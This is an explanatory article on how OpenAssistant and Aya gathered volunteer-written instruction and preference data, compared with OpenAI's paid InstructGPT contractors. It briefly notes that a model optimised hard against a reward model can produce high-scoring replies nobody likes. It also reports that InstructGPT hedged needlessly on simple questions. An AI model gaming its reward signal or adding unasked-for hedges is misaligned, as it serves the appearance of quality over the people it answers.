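# Volunteer-built instruction and preference datasets: OpenAssistant and Aya

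## What instruction and preference data are, and who normally makes them

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a text, using an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the internet. To turn it into an assistant, they train it further on a much smaller set of data about how an assistant should behave. Some of this is instruction data, which pairs prompts (what the user writes) with replies (what the assistant answers). The rest is preference data, which records people's judgements about which replies to the same prompt are better.

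AI companies have usually paid people to make instruction and preference data, then kept it private. In 2023 two open projects asked unpaid volunteers to make it instead. OpenAssistant, organised by the non-profit LAION, gathered conversations, quality labels and rankings from over 13,500 people (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). Aya, a project of Cohere For AI, the research lab of the company Cohere, gathered prompts and replies in 65 languages through a platform with 2,997 registered users (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, *Aya Dataset*, 2024). Both projects were trying to match or improve on the paid arrangement.

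### From text predictor to assistant

The method that both the companies and the open projects had in mind comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in three steps. An invented example of a prompt is "My landlord is keeping my deposit over a scuffed wall. Write a short, polite email asking for it back."

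A pretrained model treats this as the opening of a document and continues it. It might well produce the rest of a forum post, with the dates of the tenancy and a second complaint about the boiler. That continuation is likely, but it doesn't help the tenant. GPT-3 behaved this way in one of the examples published by Ouyang and colleagues. A prompt in French asked for a story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 replied with several more requests for stories.

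In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, developers continue the model's training on demonstrations, which are replies written by people. For the deposit prompt, a person writes the email to the landlord. Developers collect thousands of demonstrations on all sorts of prompts, and training on them makes the model better at predicting what a person wrote in reply. Given the deposit prompt, the model now produces an email.

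The fine-tuned model writes, say, four emails. One is short and civil, one is civil but runs to a full page, one cites a housing law that doesn't exist, and one threatens to sue. An annotator ranks them in that order. A ranking of four replies contains six pairwise judgements (short beats long, long beats invented law, and so on). Developers use many such pairs to train a separate model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. Training pushes that number up for replies people preferred and down for the ones they rejected.

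**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).** Nobody has to write or rank anything at this stage. The assistant model writes a new email, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the assistant model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This repeats over tens of thousands of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty whenever the model drifted far from its fine-tuned starting point. The reward model is only an estimate of what annotators would say, so optimising hard against it can produce replies that score well but that no one likes.

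It matters a good deal who the annotators are and what instructions they get, because their habits carry over into the finished assistant. InstructGPT, for example, tended to hedge, sometimes telling users that a simple question had no single answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model had learned this preference.

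Training on instruction and preference data improved replies so much that annotators preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### What OpenAI paid for

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and chose them using a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model replies, and Ouyang and colleagues compared the candidates' answers with the researchers' own. Candidates also wrote replies to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers graded those replies from 1 to 7. The test also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. The researchers used soft cutoffs of roughly 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 for writing, but the final choice was subjective.

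The people who passed got an onboarding course, detailed written instructions for each task and a chat room where researchers answered their questions. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small because frequent communication is easier with a few people who do the job full time.

At first the contractors also had to write the prompts, because GPT-3's customers rarely sent it anything that looked like an instruction. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the SFT training set. That figure overstates the work involved, because for some prompts a contractor wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers then generated multiple data points by sampling different examples. The replies were also short. Half of the demonstrations for contractors' own prompts were 18 tokens or fewer, where a token is a word or part of one.

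Customers supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model. For each prompt, a contractor saw four to nine replies, scored each from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, and then ranked the replies. Ranking nine replies gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so there were far more comparisons than prompts. The last step, RLHF, used another 31,144 customer prompts with no human labels.

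The resulting data was decent but well short of a gold standard. Any two contractors agreed on which reply was better about 73% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, without the screening test, to see whether people who had made none of the training data would like the model too. This group preferred the model at about the same rate as the original contractors, and its members agreed with one another 77% of the time. These figures give little reason to think that screening made the rankings more consistent, although agreement is not the same as quality and the second group was checking the model rather than making data. Most comparisons also had a single annotator, "for cost reasons", so OpenAI usually could not tell a contested judgement from an obvious one.

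OpenAI described this procedure in unusual detail, including excerpts from the contractors' instructions, but released neither the demonstrations nor the rankings. It also did not say how much it paid the contractors, either per hour or in total.

### The other producers

Contractors are one of four sources of this data. The cheapest source is another language model. In March 2023, a Stanford team built Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 52,000 prompt-reply pairs that the team had generated with OpenAI's model. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to academic researchers the month before. In *Hello Dolly* (2023), Databricks called it surprising that such a small dataset gave LLaMA "ChatGPT-like interactivity".

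The drawbacks were partly legal. Databricks, a data-storage and analytics company, had trained its first assistant, Dolly, on the Alpaca data. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that customers most often asked whether they could use Dolly commercially, and that the answer was no. OpenAI's terms of service forbade anyone to build a competing model from its models' output. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), a survey of how open the supposedly open assistants were, raised an intellectual objection as well, describing training on another model's replies as "in effect parasitizing on the human labour" that went into the source model. On this view, synthetic data still depends on paid annotators, but their work is one step removed and harder to see.

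Databricks got around its legal problem by having its employees write the data. It ran a contest among its staff of about 5,000, who produced a little over 15,000 pairs, which became the training data for Dolly 2.0 in April 2023. Databricks took seven task categories from the InstructGPT paper, such as brainstorming and summarisation, and added a free-form one. It told contributors not to use generative AI, and to take nothing from the web except Wikipedia. Halfway through, it began letting people answer their colleagues' questions. It kept the guidelines brief so that more people would finish the task, "possibly at the cost of rigorous compliance". It released everything under a licence that permits commercial use.

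Employee data is quick to collect and free of legal problems, but it requires a company with thousands of staff and some spare working hours. The staff are also unrepresentative of people in general. Ghodsi acknowledged this in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), saying that the contributors lived in 40 countries but worked for a tech company and were mostly men, with "very few doctors, very few musicians" among them.

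Volunteers work without wages, but a project still needs software, publicity and moderators' time, and the organiser has little of the control that an employer has. A volunteer can stop halfway through, pick only the enjoyable tasks, paste in text from a chatbot or join just to cause trouble. In return, a project can reach far more people than the 40 OpenAI hired, including speakers of languages for which no vendor has a workforce.

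### Why open researchers wanted human data in early 2023

University groups and hobbyists who wanted to build an assistant mostly couldn't get instruction and preference data made by people. Meta's LLaMA had given researchers a strong pretrained model, and turning a model into an assistant took only modest computing. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT and RLHF together took under 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0* reported a wave of ChatGPT-like releases over the two months before Dolly 2.0, and many of those used synthetic instructions.

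Köpf and colleagues complained that human feedback was expensive to create and often stayed proprietary. Most open datasets, they wrote, held text that language models had generated from fixed lists of instruction types, which limited its complexity and creativity. They saw a particular problem for safety research, since only a few labs could study alignment using human feedback data. *Opening up ChatGPT* similarly called the lack of preference data a major bottleneck for small teams and an obstacle to reproducing results.

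OpenAssistant planned to reproduce OpenAI's InstructGPT method in the open. LAION told prospective contributors in its documentation that the project used InstructGPT's approach, and a slide in OpenAssistant's *Vision & Roadmap* reads "We follow InstructGPT". The project aimed to collect about 50,000 demonstrations, nearly four times OpenAI's number. LAION also hedged with a sister dataset, presented in *The OIG Dataset*, that was almost purely synthetic and built on the hypothesis that a good chatbot might not need RLHF.

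The hedge now looks justified, at least for demonstrations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that synthetic generation has "largely won" for instruction data, because strong models now write better replies than most people can at scale. The evidence on preference data is more mixed. Academic studies found that models' judgements worked about as well as people's, but the leading labs still guarded their human preference data as a competitive advantage. So the case for volunteer-written replies has weakened considerably since early 2023, more than the case for volunteer rankings.

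### The separate complaint of non-English speakers

More than 96% of OpenAI's data was in English, so releasing it would have done little for someone who wanted an assistant in Yoruba or Sinhala. InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages to some extent, but Ouyang and colleagues noticed that it often answered them in English.

Singh and colleagues argued that instruction data in general had the same problem. Their comparison of existing datasets shows that the share of English is only part of the problem.

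| Dataset | Pairs | Languages | Share in English | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 1 | 100% | Language model |
| P3 | 12 million | 1 | 100% | Templates over English datasets |
| Llama 2's instruction data | not given | 27 | 90% | Human annotation |
| Okapi | 158,000 | 26 | 45% | Machine translation |
| xP3 | 81 million | 46 | 39% | Templates over English datasets |
| Bactrian-X | 3.4 million | 52 | 2% | Machine translation and a language model |
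| Aya Dataset | 204,000 | 65 | 2% | Human annotation |

Bactrian-X has as small a share of English as Aya does, so data in other languages did exist, but it came from machine translation or templates. Machine translation introduces errors and keeps the culture of the original, so a question about filing American taxes is still about American taxes in Telugu. Templates turn an old dataset into prompts by inserting each item into a fixed sentence, such as "Is this review positive or negative?" The result is thousands of near-identical prompts, which teach a model little about the range of things people ask. Before Aya, the only entry in the table with human-written replies was Llama 2's, and it was 90% English.

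Singh and colleagues also described a double bind for people who speak poorly served languages. They often lack both the data and the computing power to improve models for their languages themselves, and they pay more to use existing models, which break their languages into more tokens. Paying annotators in 65 languages would have meant finding them first, so volunteers were arguably the only realistic source. This makes Aya's case for using volunteers rather different from OpenAssistant's, where a paid alternative plainly existed but was out of reach.

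### What volunteers would have to show

Volunteers' data may be worse than paid annotators', since OpenAI's contractors had a screening test, training and a researcher to ask, while volunteers mostly had a website and a page of guidelines. However, the contractors' data didn't set a very high standard, because they agreed with each other only 73% of the time and many of their replies were very short.

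OpenAI acknowledged that its forty contractors were a narrow group. A few thousand people who hear about an AI project online and volunteer their free time could be narrow in a different way.

OpenAI's researchers could check a contractor's work and stop hiring that person if it was poor. On an open platform, other volunteers do most of the checking, and they have been screened no more than the people whose work they judge.

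## How OpenAssistant collected, checked and ranked its conversations

Several people reviewed each message an OpenAssistant volunteer wrote. When a prompt had more than one reply, several people ranked the replies. Volunteer moderators dealt with whatever the other volunteers reported. Köpf and colleagues counted more than 625,000 completed tasks, and most of that effort went into checking.

In slides dated 4 January 2023, OpenAssistant was still inviting feedback on the design and hoped to start collecting data on 15 January. The oldest message in its final release dates from 16 January. The first release, OASST1, contains what volunteers had written by 12 April, a little over twelve weeks later.

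### One small task at a time

OpenAssistant stored its conversations as trees. A volunteer acting as the prompter wrote an opening prompt. Other volunteers, acting as the assistant, each wrote a reply to it, and someone in the prompter's role then wrote a follow-up to each reply. Each branch, read from the opening prompt down, is an ordinary conversation between a user and an assistant. According to the January slides, the prompter always had to have a task in mind rather than make small talk, and the assistant had to help complete it.

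The site handed out five kinds of task:

- Writing an opening prompt.
- Replying as the assistant. This took the most effort, since a good reply often meant looking things up, but many volunteers said they enjoyed it most because the topics were so varied.
- Replying as the prompter, perhaps to clarify the request, ask a further question or change direction. The project cared more about variety than quality here.
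- Labelling a message that someone else had written.
- Ranking two or more assistant replies to the same prompt.

Volunteers could choose a kind of task or let the site pick one at random. The random choice favoured the tasks most needed for the trees at the time. Volunteers could also do tasks by messaging a bot directly on the chat service Discord.

Köpf and colleagues split the work into single steps because volunteers leave. If the site had asked pairs of volunteers to hold six-message conversations, one person quitting after the third message would have left the project with half a conversation and frustrated the other volunteer. With single steps, whatever a person finished stayed in the tree, and the next volunteer could continue from there. The site also grew many trees at once, so nobody had to wait for a particular person to answer. It allowed each volunteer at most eight unfinished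 tasks within five minutes, which made it harder for one person to tie up the trees by opening tasks and abandoning them.

The drawback is that strangers continue each other's conversations. The person writing a follow-up may not have asked the original question, and so has to imagine what the asker would want to know next. Different people can also write the assistant's replies, so it may sound patient in one and terse in the next. The project asked contributors to keep the assistant's style and tone consistent, but that is hard when they are continuing the work of someone they have never met.

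### The prompt lottery and the life of a tree

Writing opening prompts was especially popular, but each prompt created a lot of work for other people. If every prompt had become a tree, volunteers would have worked on tens of thousands of conversations and finished few of them. The project therefore used a lottery to choose which prompts to continue, while the others waited. Under the published settings, at most 100 trees could be active at once, and the site stopped asking for new prompts in a language when more than 1,000 were waiting.

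Of the 66,497 trees in OASST1, 52,159 consist of a single opening prompt still waiting to be drawn in the lottery. The settings must have changed during collection, because 1,000 waiting prompts in each of 35 languages would total only 35,000. Köpf and colleagues confirm this, and the values they published are the ones in force when they wrote the paper.

LAION's *Get Message Tree State*, a page of the platform's technical documentation, lists ten possible states for a message tree. The two scoring states presumably concern merging volunteers' rankings into one order.

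| State | What is happening |
|---|---|
| Initial prompt review | Volunteers review the opening prompt |
| Prompt lottery waiting | The prompt waits for the platform to draw it |
| Growing | Volunteers write and review replies and follow-ups |
| Backlog ranking | The tree waits for its turn to be ranked |
| Ranking | Volunteers rank the assistant replies |
| Ready for scoring | The platform has the rankings but has yet to merge them |
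| Scoring failed | The merging went wrong |
| Ready for export | The tree is complete |
| Aborted, low grade | The tree stopped because its messages were poor |
| Halted by moderator | A moderator or an automatic rule stopped the tree |

To keep ranking work available, the platform released another tree from the backlog whenever a tree ended and fewer than 20 ranking tasks were open in a language.

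It is slightly unclear whether volunteers reviewed prompts before or after the lottery. Köpf and colleagues say the platform drew a prompt first and then sent it for review. But OpenAssistant also released a file of prompts that had passed review, and some of these were still in the lottery, so volunteers must have reviewed at least some prompts before the draw. In either case, the project wanted several people to look at a prompt before anyone answered it, because a few dozen tasks might depend on it. When a moderator deletes a message, everything below it in the tree must also be deleted, including good replies.

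Reviewers saw one message at a time, along with the conversation leading up to it. They first marked whether the message was spam, then answered yes-or-no questions about rule-breaking, which covered the wrong language, private information about someone, hate speech, sexual content and prompts with no clear request. Finally, they rated the message on five-point scales for qualities such as overall quality, creativity, humour and politeness. Spam votes could remove a message automatically, while rule-breaking labels sent it to a moderator. The project kept the ratings for later use, for example by researchers who want only the best replies.

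Under the published settings, reviewers got the full set of questions for every opening prompt and assistant reply, but for only one in ten of the prompter's follow-ups. For the rest, they had to answer only the mandatory questions.

Each message needed three reviews and an acceptance score of at least 0.6. The score is presumably the share of reviewers who did not mark the message as spam. If so, a message with three reviews needed two approvals, which give a score of 0.67.

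If each reviewer independently misses one bad message in five, a single reviewer lets 20% of bad messages through, and a majority vote of three lets through about 10%. That gain is useful but modest, and it shrinks if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as they probably do when a reply is confidently wrong about something technical. The project addressed this in LAION's *Classifying an assistant reply* by asking reviewers to skip any reply whose accuracy they couldn't determine.

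### The work behind one tree

OpenAssistant's description of its dataset includes part of a real conversation tree. It begins with a prompter asking why we can't divide by 0. Two replies explain the reason. A prompter responds to one of them that maths is confusing and brings up irrational numbers, which another assistant reply explains.

Under the published settings, the platform aimed for nine messages in a tree like this: an opening prompt, two assistant replies, one follow-up to each reply, and two assistant replies to each follow-up (1 + 2 + 2 + 4). Every message needed three reviews, and every pair of competing replies needed three rankings.

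| Part of the tree | Messages to write | Reviews | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening prompt | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Replies to the opening prompt | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Follow-ups | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Replies to the follow-ups | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 27 | 9 |

The tree takes 45 tasks if reviewers accept every message, and 36 of them (80%) are checking. If reviewers reject a message, someone has to write a replacement and three more people have to review it.

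The totals for the whole project look similar. People wrote 152,867 of the messages in OASST1. Writing them accounts for about a quarter of the 625,000 tasks, so roughly three quarters were checks of some kind. Completed trees averaged 8.4 messages, just under the goal of nine.

With the same effort, OpenAssistant could have produced more than twice as many trees if it had collected only one review per message and one ranking per pair of replies, which would have taken 21 tasks per tree. OpenAI made that choice for most of its comparisons, but it knew its contractors. OpenAssistant knew almost nothing about the person behind any given message, and relied mainly on extra reviews to make up for that.

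### What the project told its volunteers

In its *Guidelines*, LAION asked for polite, friendly and concise assistant replies containing only information that a credible source could back up. It asked prompters to write about real needs and to mix questions that have clear answers with ones that don't. The developers somewhat undercut the request for concise replies by putting a progress bar under the text box to encourage people to write more.

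The project gave volunteers more detailed instructions for risky topics such as medicine, law and chemistry. A volunteer playing the assistant had to describe the dangers, remind the user that a language model can get things wrong, and tell the user not to act on the reply without a professional's opinion. If a user asked for the assistant's opinion, the volunteer had to present at least two common viewpoints without adopting any of them. The project also forbade information that could help someone harm themselves if there was reason to suspect they meant to, and any text that broke the law in Germany, the UK, the US or the contributor's own country.

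Köpf and colleagues preferred to warn users about a dangerous activity and let them decide, rather than refuse whole categories of request. They compared this approach to informed consent, and reserved refusals for requests that were illegal or highly inappropriate.

The rules for prompters limited how often refusals could come up. They barred volunteers from writing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around an assistant's restrictions, and prompts that could only be answered safely with a refusal. This presumably kept a lot of unpleasant material off the site and saved volunteers from repeatedly turning down the same requests. However, it also meant that volunteers wrote fewer examples of refusals for a model to learn from. Köpf and colleagues noted that developers could still add separate filters to a finished model. When the project released its first models in April 2023, one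 of its developers, Stanley (2023), wrote that its chat site would soon use a safety tool called blade2blade.

Volunteers were told to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first when ranking replies. A reply that admitted to not knowing the answer was to rank below a correct reply and above an incorrect one. Volunteers had to mark replies down for missing warnings, poor formatting or padding, and were told not to favor replies for being long or for matching their own beliefs. LAION's *Ranking assistant replies* added that they should compare every reply with the others, rather than move only the best and worst and leave the rest in their original order.

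### Merging several rankings into one

Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and they often disagreed, so the project had to turn their rankings into a single order. It used a variant of a voting method called ranked pairs, or Tideman's method, which works as follows:

1. For each pair of replies, count how many volunteers put one above the other.
2. Sort these results from the strongest preference to the weakest.
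3. Go down the list and accept each result, unless it would form a loop with results already accepted. Skip any that would.
4. Read the final order off the accepted results.

Loops are the reason for going to this trouble. Imagine that nine volunteers rank three replies. Four of them choose the order A, B, C, three choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. Each of these rankings makes sense on its own, but the pairwise counts go round in a circle:

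- B beats C by 7 votes to 2.
- A beats B by 6 votes to 3.
- C beats A by 5 votes to 4.

Ranked pairs first accepts the 7–2 result, which puts B above C, and then the 6–3 result, which puts A above B. Together these put A above C, so the method skips the 5–4 result for C over A because it would create a cycle. The final order is A, B, C.

Ranked pairs places A above C, although a majority of the nine preferred C to A. Any order would have gone against some majority here, and ranked pairs goes against the narrowest one. A simpler scheme, with two points for a first place and one for a second, would have tied A and B on ten points each, even though people preferred A to B by two to one.

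Under the published settings, none of these steps changes the result, because each prompt has only two replies and a loop needs at least three. Three volunteers vote on the single pair, so there is always a majority, and the reply it prefers wins.

Volunteers sometimes ranked three or more replies. According to LAION's *Get Leaderboard*, the platform counted how many of a person's replies finished first, second or third, and a reply can only finish third if there are at least three. But even with three replies, three volunteers can produce a loop only if every pair splits 2–1. No result is then weaker than the others, so the outcome depends on the order in which the software processes them, and ranked pairs therefore mainly helps when more than three people vote.

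Having three votes probably mattered more than the method of merging them. Suppose one reply in every pair is truly better, and each of OpenAI's contractors independently spots it with the same probability. Their 73% agreement rate then implies that one contractor is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 93% of the time. Real preferences are less clear-cut than this simple model assumes, and volunteers may have been less consistent than contractors. But in the same model, a majority vote of three volunteers who are each right 75% of the time would be right about 84% of the time, matching a single contractor.

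Merging the rankings also discards information. Each assistant reply in OASST1 has a single rank, which is the same whether three volunteers agreed or one dissented. Anyone training a reward model on the ranks alone can't tell a clear preference from a contested one.

OpenAssistant also departed from OpenAI's method by having volunteers mostly rank replies written by people rather than by a model. Köpf and colleagues explain that they were collecting these rankings anyway, to control quality, filter spam and pick out the best parts of the dataset. LAION's *Introduction to Open Assistant for developers* mentions ranking a model's replies as a possible future addition.

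### Points, red flags and the Trollboard

The project couldn't pay people for good work, so it gave them points. Replying as the assistant earned more than writing a prompt, because it took more effort. Much of the reward came later, based on other volunteers' judgments. Volunteers gained points if reviewers accepted their replies and others ranked them highly, and could lose points if people marked the replies as spam or voted them down. Points raised a volunteer's level and position on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. The platform also recorded how many days in a row each person had contributed, and how many of their rankings counted as "good", which probably means they matched the consensus.

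These incentives reward people for writing what other volunteers will like, which works well only when those volunteers can recognise a good answer. Otherwise, a plausible mistake earns as many points as a correct answer, and a volunteer who knows better has a reason not to disagree.

Moderators had a separate leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked volunteers by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their messages had received. This helped moderators find likely troublemakers quickly. There were far too few moderators to read everything, and Köpf and colleagues found the Trollboard an effective way to cope. A moderator could delete a single message or everything a person had written. The platform kept deleted messages, marked as deleted, but excluded them from the training data.

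Some of the moderation was automatic. Any volunteer could red-flag a message. Under the published settings, the platform deleted a reply that got more than four red flags, and ended the whole tree if the flagged message was its opening prompt. It also halted a tree if more than 25 people skipped replying to one of its messages. This rule is sensible, since a prompt that so many people skip is probably impossible to answer, unpleasant or very dull.

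One Spanish reply from February 2023, apparently to a question about cooking, told the reader to heat the pan to 25,000 degrees and ended with an obscene suggestion. It received 11 red flags and 12 thumbs down, failed its review and was deleted, while the rest of its conversation tree was completed. Replies like this are easy to catch because they are obviously not sincere. Spam filtering also removes honest mistakes, and OpenAssistant notes that a wrong language tag was a frequent reason for deletion.

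Text copied from ChatGPT was harder to deal with. ChatGPT was a few weeks old when collection began, and pasting one of its answers was the easiest way to earn points for a long, polite, well-formatted reply. The project forbade this, banned people it caught and deleted their contributions. It searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model" and asked reviewers to mark down any reply that seemed to come from a chatbot. LAION suggested that reviewers could try a detector such as ZeroGPT, but warned that these tools sometimes miss chatbot text and sometimes flag human writing.

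The search for giveaway phrases could flag answers that followed the project's own guidelines. On medical and legal questions, volunteers had to remind the user that the assistant was a language model and could be wrong, so a conscientious volunteer might easily have written a phrase that the filter flagged. Someone who pasted in a ChatGPT answer and cut the first sentence would have got past the filter. Köpf and colleagues conceded that their checks couldn't remove all of the ChatGPT text and that users of the data might need to filter it further.

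### What the volunteers produced

OASST1 contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, nearly three per message. Language models wrote 8,576 of the messages, which the dataset marks as synthetic. At least some came from the project's own early models. In one sample record, one of these models wrote a story, and three volunteers reviewed it as they would have reviewed a person's reply.

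| Part of OASST1 | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages in the prompter's role | 91,829 |
| Messages in the assistant's role | 69,614 |
| All conversation trees | 66,497 |
| Trees with only a prompt, waiting in the lottery | 52,159 |
| Complete trees | 10,968 |
| Messages in complete trees | 92,365 |

Only about one tree in six was complete, so there are far fewer usable conversations than trees. The main training file, with 10,364 trees and 88,838 messages, is slightly smaller than the set of complete trees, probably because OpenAssistant left out spam and deleted messages. The prompts left in the lottery contain no demonstrations or preferences, but a developer can still have a model or a paid annotator answer them.

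The project did meet its goal for demonstrations. In the release announcement, Stanley put the total at over 50,000 prompt-reply pairs, although a small number of volunteers wrote a large share of the messages. The project released the data under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Each message includes its reviewers' average ratings and a code that stands for its author, so other researchers can set a stricter threshold than 0.6 or check how much one person contributed.

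English accounts for 45% of the messages and Spanish for another 27%. No other language reached 10,000 messages. The large share of English was to be expected, because the project grew out of an English-speaking community of machine-learning enthusiasts. Spanish has a large share because well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community promoted the project. Köpf and colleagues thank one of them, Carlos Santana, by name.

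Below that, message counts depend more on who heard about the project than on how many people speak the language. Catalan has 2,260 messages, more than Italian or Japanese, and Basque has 947, more than Arabic's 666. Twenty-two languages have fewer than 1,000 messages each. A small group of speakers also finds it harder to complete a tree, because three people have to review every message and three have to rank every set of replies. Bengali has 82 messages. Slovak has 19, which is enough for two trees of the intended size.

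## How Aya collected and checked data in 65 languages

Each Aya entry was one prompt with one reply, and a single volunteer could write both. A language with only a few contributors could therefore still end up with usable data, whereas a Bengali or Slovak speaker could do little alone on OpenAssistant. The drawback was that Aya collected no multi-turn conversations and no rankings of competing replies.

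Cohere For AI led the project and supplied the computing. Volunteers worked on it from about May to December 2023.

### Writing, editing and rating

The site offered three tasks. In one, volunteers wrote a new prompt and reply, ideally about their own culture, history or region. A Malay speaker asked what nasi lemak is and answered that it is rice cooked in coconut milk, sometimes with pandan leaves for the smell. A Persian speaker asked how many nests the pigeon tower at Meybod has and answered four thousand.

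Volunteers also edited existing pairs, a task Aya calls re-annotation. They gave each pair a thumbs up or a thumbs down, then rewrote anything that was wrong with it. Many of the existing replies were a single word, so Aya encouraged volunteers to add detail.

The remaining task was to rate other people's edits. A volunteer saw the pair before and after the edit, along with the editor's name, and scored the new version from 1 (much worse than the original) to 5 (much better). Anyone who gave less than a 5 could edit the pair again. Showing the name may have led people to score their friends' edits higher, especially in languages where the same few volunteers met every week.

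The sequence follows find-fix-verify, a crowdwork method that Michael Bernstein and colleagues devised for Soylent, a word processor that sent text to paid crowdworkers. One group marked what needed fixing, different people rewrote it, and others voted on the rewrites. This makes it harder for one careless person to miss a problem and then approve the result. Aya combined the first two steps by having whoever gave the thumbs down also rewrite the text, but someone else verified the rewrite.

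New pairs went into the editing queue and edits went to the rating task, so in principle someone would check everything. But unlike OpenAssistant, Aya didn't require a set number of reviews, and Singh and colleagues concede that there is no guarantee every entry was audited.

Aya's written criteria were short. The prompt and reply had to be free of spelling and grammar mistakes, the prompt had to give a clear instruction, and the reply had to be correct and in full sentences. Volunteers were not allowed to use a language model to write new pairs. Aya let them decide questions that differ between languages, such as how formal an assistant should be in Japanese or Yoruba, and asked anyone in doubt to imagine the voice they would expect from a language model.

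Even the rule about correctness is easy to break. In the dataset's documentation, the question in the sample pair is "What day is followed by Saturday?" The reply is that Saturday is followed by Sunday, but the right answer is Friday.

Aya wanted volunteers who knew nothing about AI, and editing existing examples also taught them what a prompt and a reply should look like. This didn't always work. One person contributed 3,684 pairs in English, Somali and Arabic that used an extract from a text as the prompt and the next part of the text as the reply, with no instruction. Adding a line that asked the model to continue the extract would have fixed them all.

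### From a bad translation to a released pair

The Aya team took pairs from 19 public datasets and translated them with NLLB (No Language Left Behind), Meta's translation model, so that volunteers had something to edit from the start. Singh and colleagues report sampling 100 examples per dataset and per language, and starting with 1 million translated pairs. These figures don't quite match, since 100 examples from each of 19 datasets in 114 languages would make about 217,000 pairs. Either way, the volunteers had far more pairs than they could get through.

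Much of the existing text that volunteers were given to rate was bad. In *An inspiring open science journey to remember* (2024), Aya's volunteer organiser for Sinhala recalls being pleasantly surprised to find Sinhala prompts already on the site, then realising that they were machine translations and mostly made no sense. Aya warned volunteers about this in its FAQ and asked them to rewrite such texts as well as rate them.

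Singh and colleagues give a real example of this kind of error. It comes from Aya's test prompts, where paid editors corrected it, but it shows what volunteers were dealing with. The English prompt is "Which is a species of fish? Bleak or Weary". A bleak is a small freshwater fish. NLLB treated both names as adjectives, so the Spanish version offers a choice between "discouraged" and "tired". If this pair had reached a Spanish-speaking volunteer, it would have gone through the following steps:

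1. The volunteer reads the Spanish prompt, sees that nobody could answer it, and gives it a thumbs down.
2. The volunteer replaces "Desanimado" with "Alburno", the Spanish name of the fish, and expands the one-word reply into a sentence.
3. The site awards three points: one for the thumbs down, one for changing the prompt and one for changing the reply.
4. Another Spanish speaker compares the two versions and gives the edit, say, a 5.
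5. When Cohere For AI assembles the dataset, it measures how much the text has changed. Replacing the fish's name alone takes nine single-character changes. The minimum is five, so the edited pair goes in.

Under the published rules, the reviewer's rating does not affect whether the pair is included. An edit rated 1 would also have qualified if it changed enough characters.

### What went into the Aya Dataset

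Aya released every pair that volunteers had written from scratch. It released an edited pair only if the combined Levenshtein distance for the prompt and the reply was at least five. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Finally, Aya left out any language with fewer than 50 contributions.

| How the pair came about | Pairs | Share |
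|---|---|---|
| A volunteer wrote it from scratch | 138,844 | 68.0% |
| Edit of a pair that a volunteer had written | 43,641 | 21.4% |
| Edit of a pair made with a template | 11,013 | 5.4% |
| Edit of a machine-translated pair | 7,757 | 3.8% |
| Edit of a pair from xP3, an older multilingual dataset | 2,859 | 1.4% |
| Total | 204,114 | 100% |

Almost nine in ten pairs therefore began with a person writing in their own words, which supports Aya's claim to have collected human data. Fewer than 8,000 of the million machine translations ended up in the dataset in edited form.

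The total includes both versions of any volunteer's pair that somebody edited. Up to 43,641 of the pairs are revisions of others in the dataset, and without them there are about 160,000. Even if every edit was to a different pair, volunteers substantially changed at most 31% of the pairs that other volunteers had written. Some of the rest needed no changes, and some were probably never reviewed.

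The five-character rule keeps out near-copies, but it also throws away small corrections that matter. If a volunteer had corrected the year of a battle from 1945 to 1954, Aya would have left the correction out because it changed only two characters. If another volunteer had written the original reply, the version with the wrong year would have stayed in.

Developers can't easily repair this afterwards. According to Singh and colleagues' documentation of the dataset, each released pair comes with its language, a code for the contributor, and a label marking it as new or edited. The listed fields don't include votes or ratings, or a link from an edit to the pair it replaced. Aya's users therefore have to judge the pairs themselves, whereas OpenAssistant's users can filter by reviewers' ratings.

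The threshold of 50 contributions was a compromise between covering many languages and having enough data in each. Kurdish was included with 79 pairs, while Malagasy has 14,597. The platform supported 182 languages, and its registered users spoke 134 of them. Aya initially focused on the 101 languages of mT5, the multilingual model it later fine-tuned, but some of those never reached the threshold. Wolof wasn't among the 101, but its speakers contributed so much that Aya included it.

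### The Dataset and the Collection

In February 2024 Cohere For AI released the Aya Dataset together with the Aya Collection, which is about 2,500 times as large. The two are easy to confuse, particularly because the documentation lists the same contributors for both.

| | Aya Dataset | Aya Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 204,114 | 513,579,625 |
| Languages | 65 | 114 |
| Method | Volunteers wrote or edited each pair | Templates applied to 44 datasets, and NLLB translations of 19 |
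| Main work by volunteers | Writing, editing and rating | Finding datasets and writing templates |

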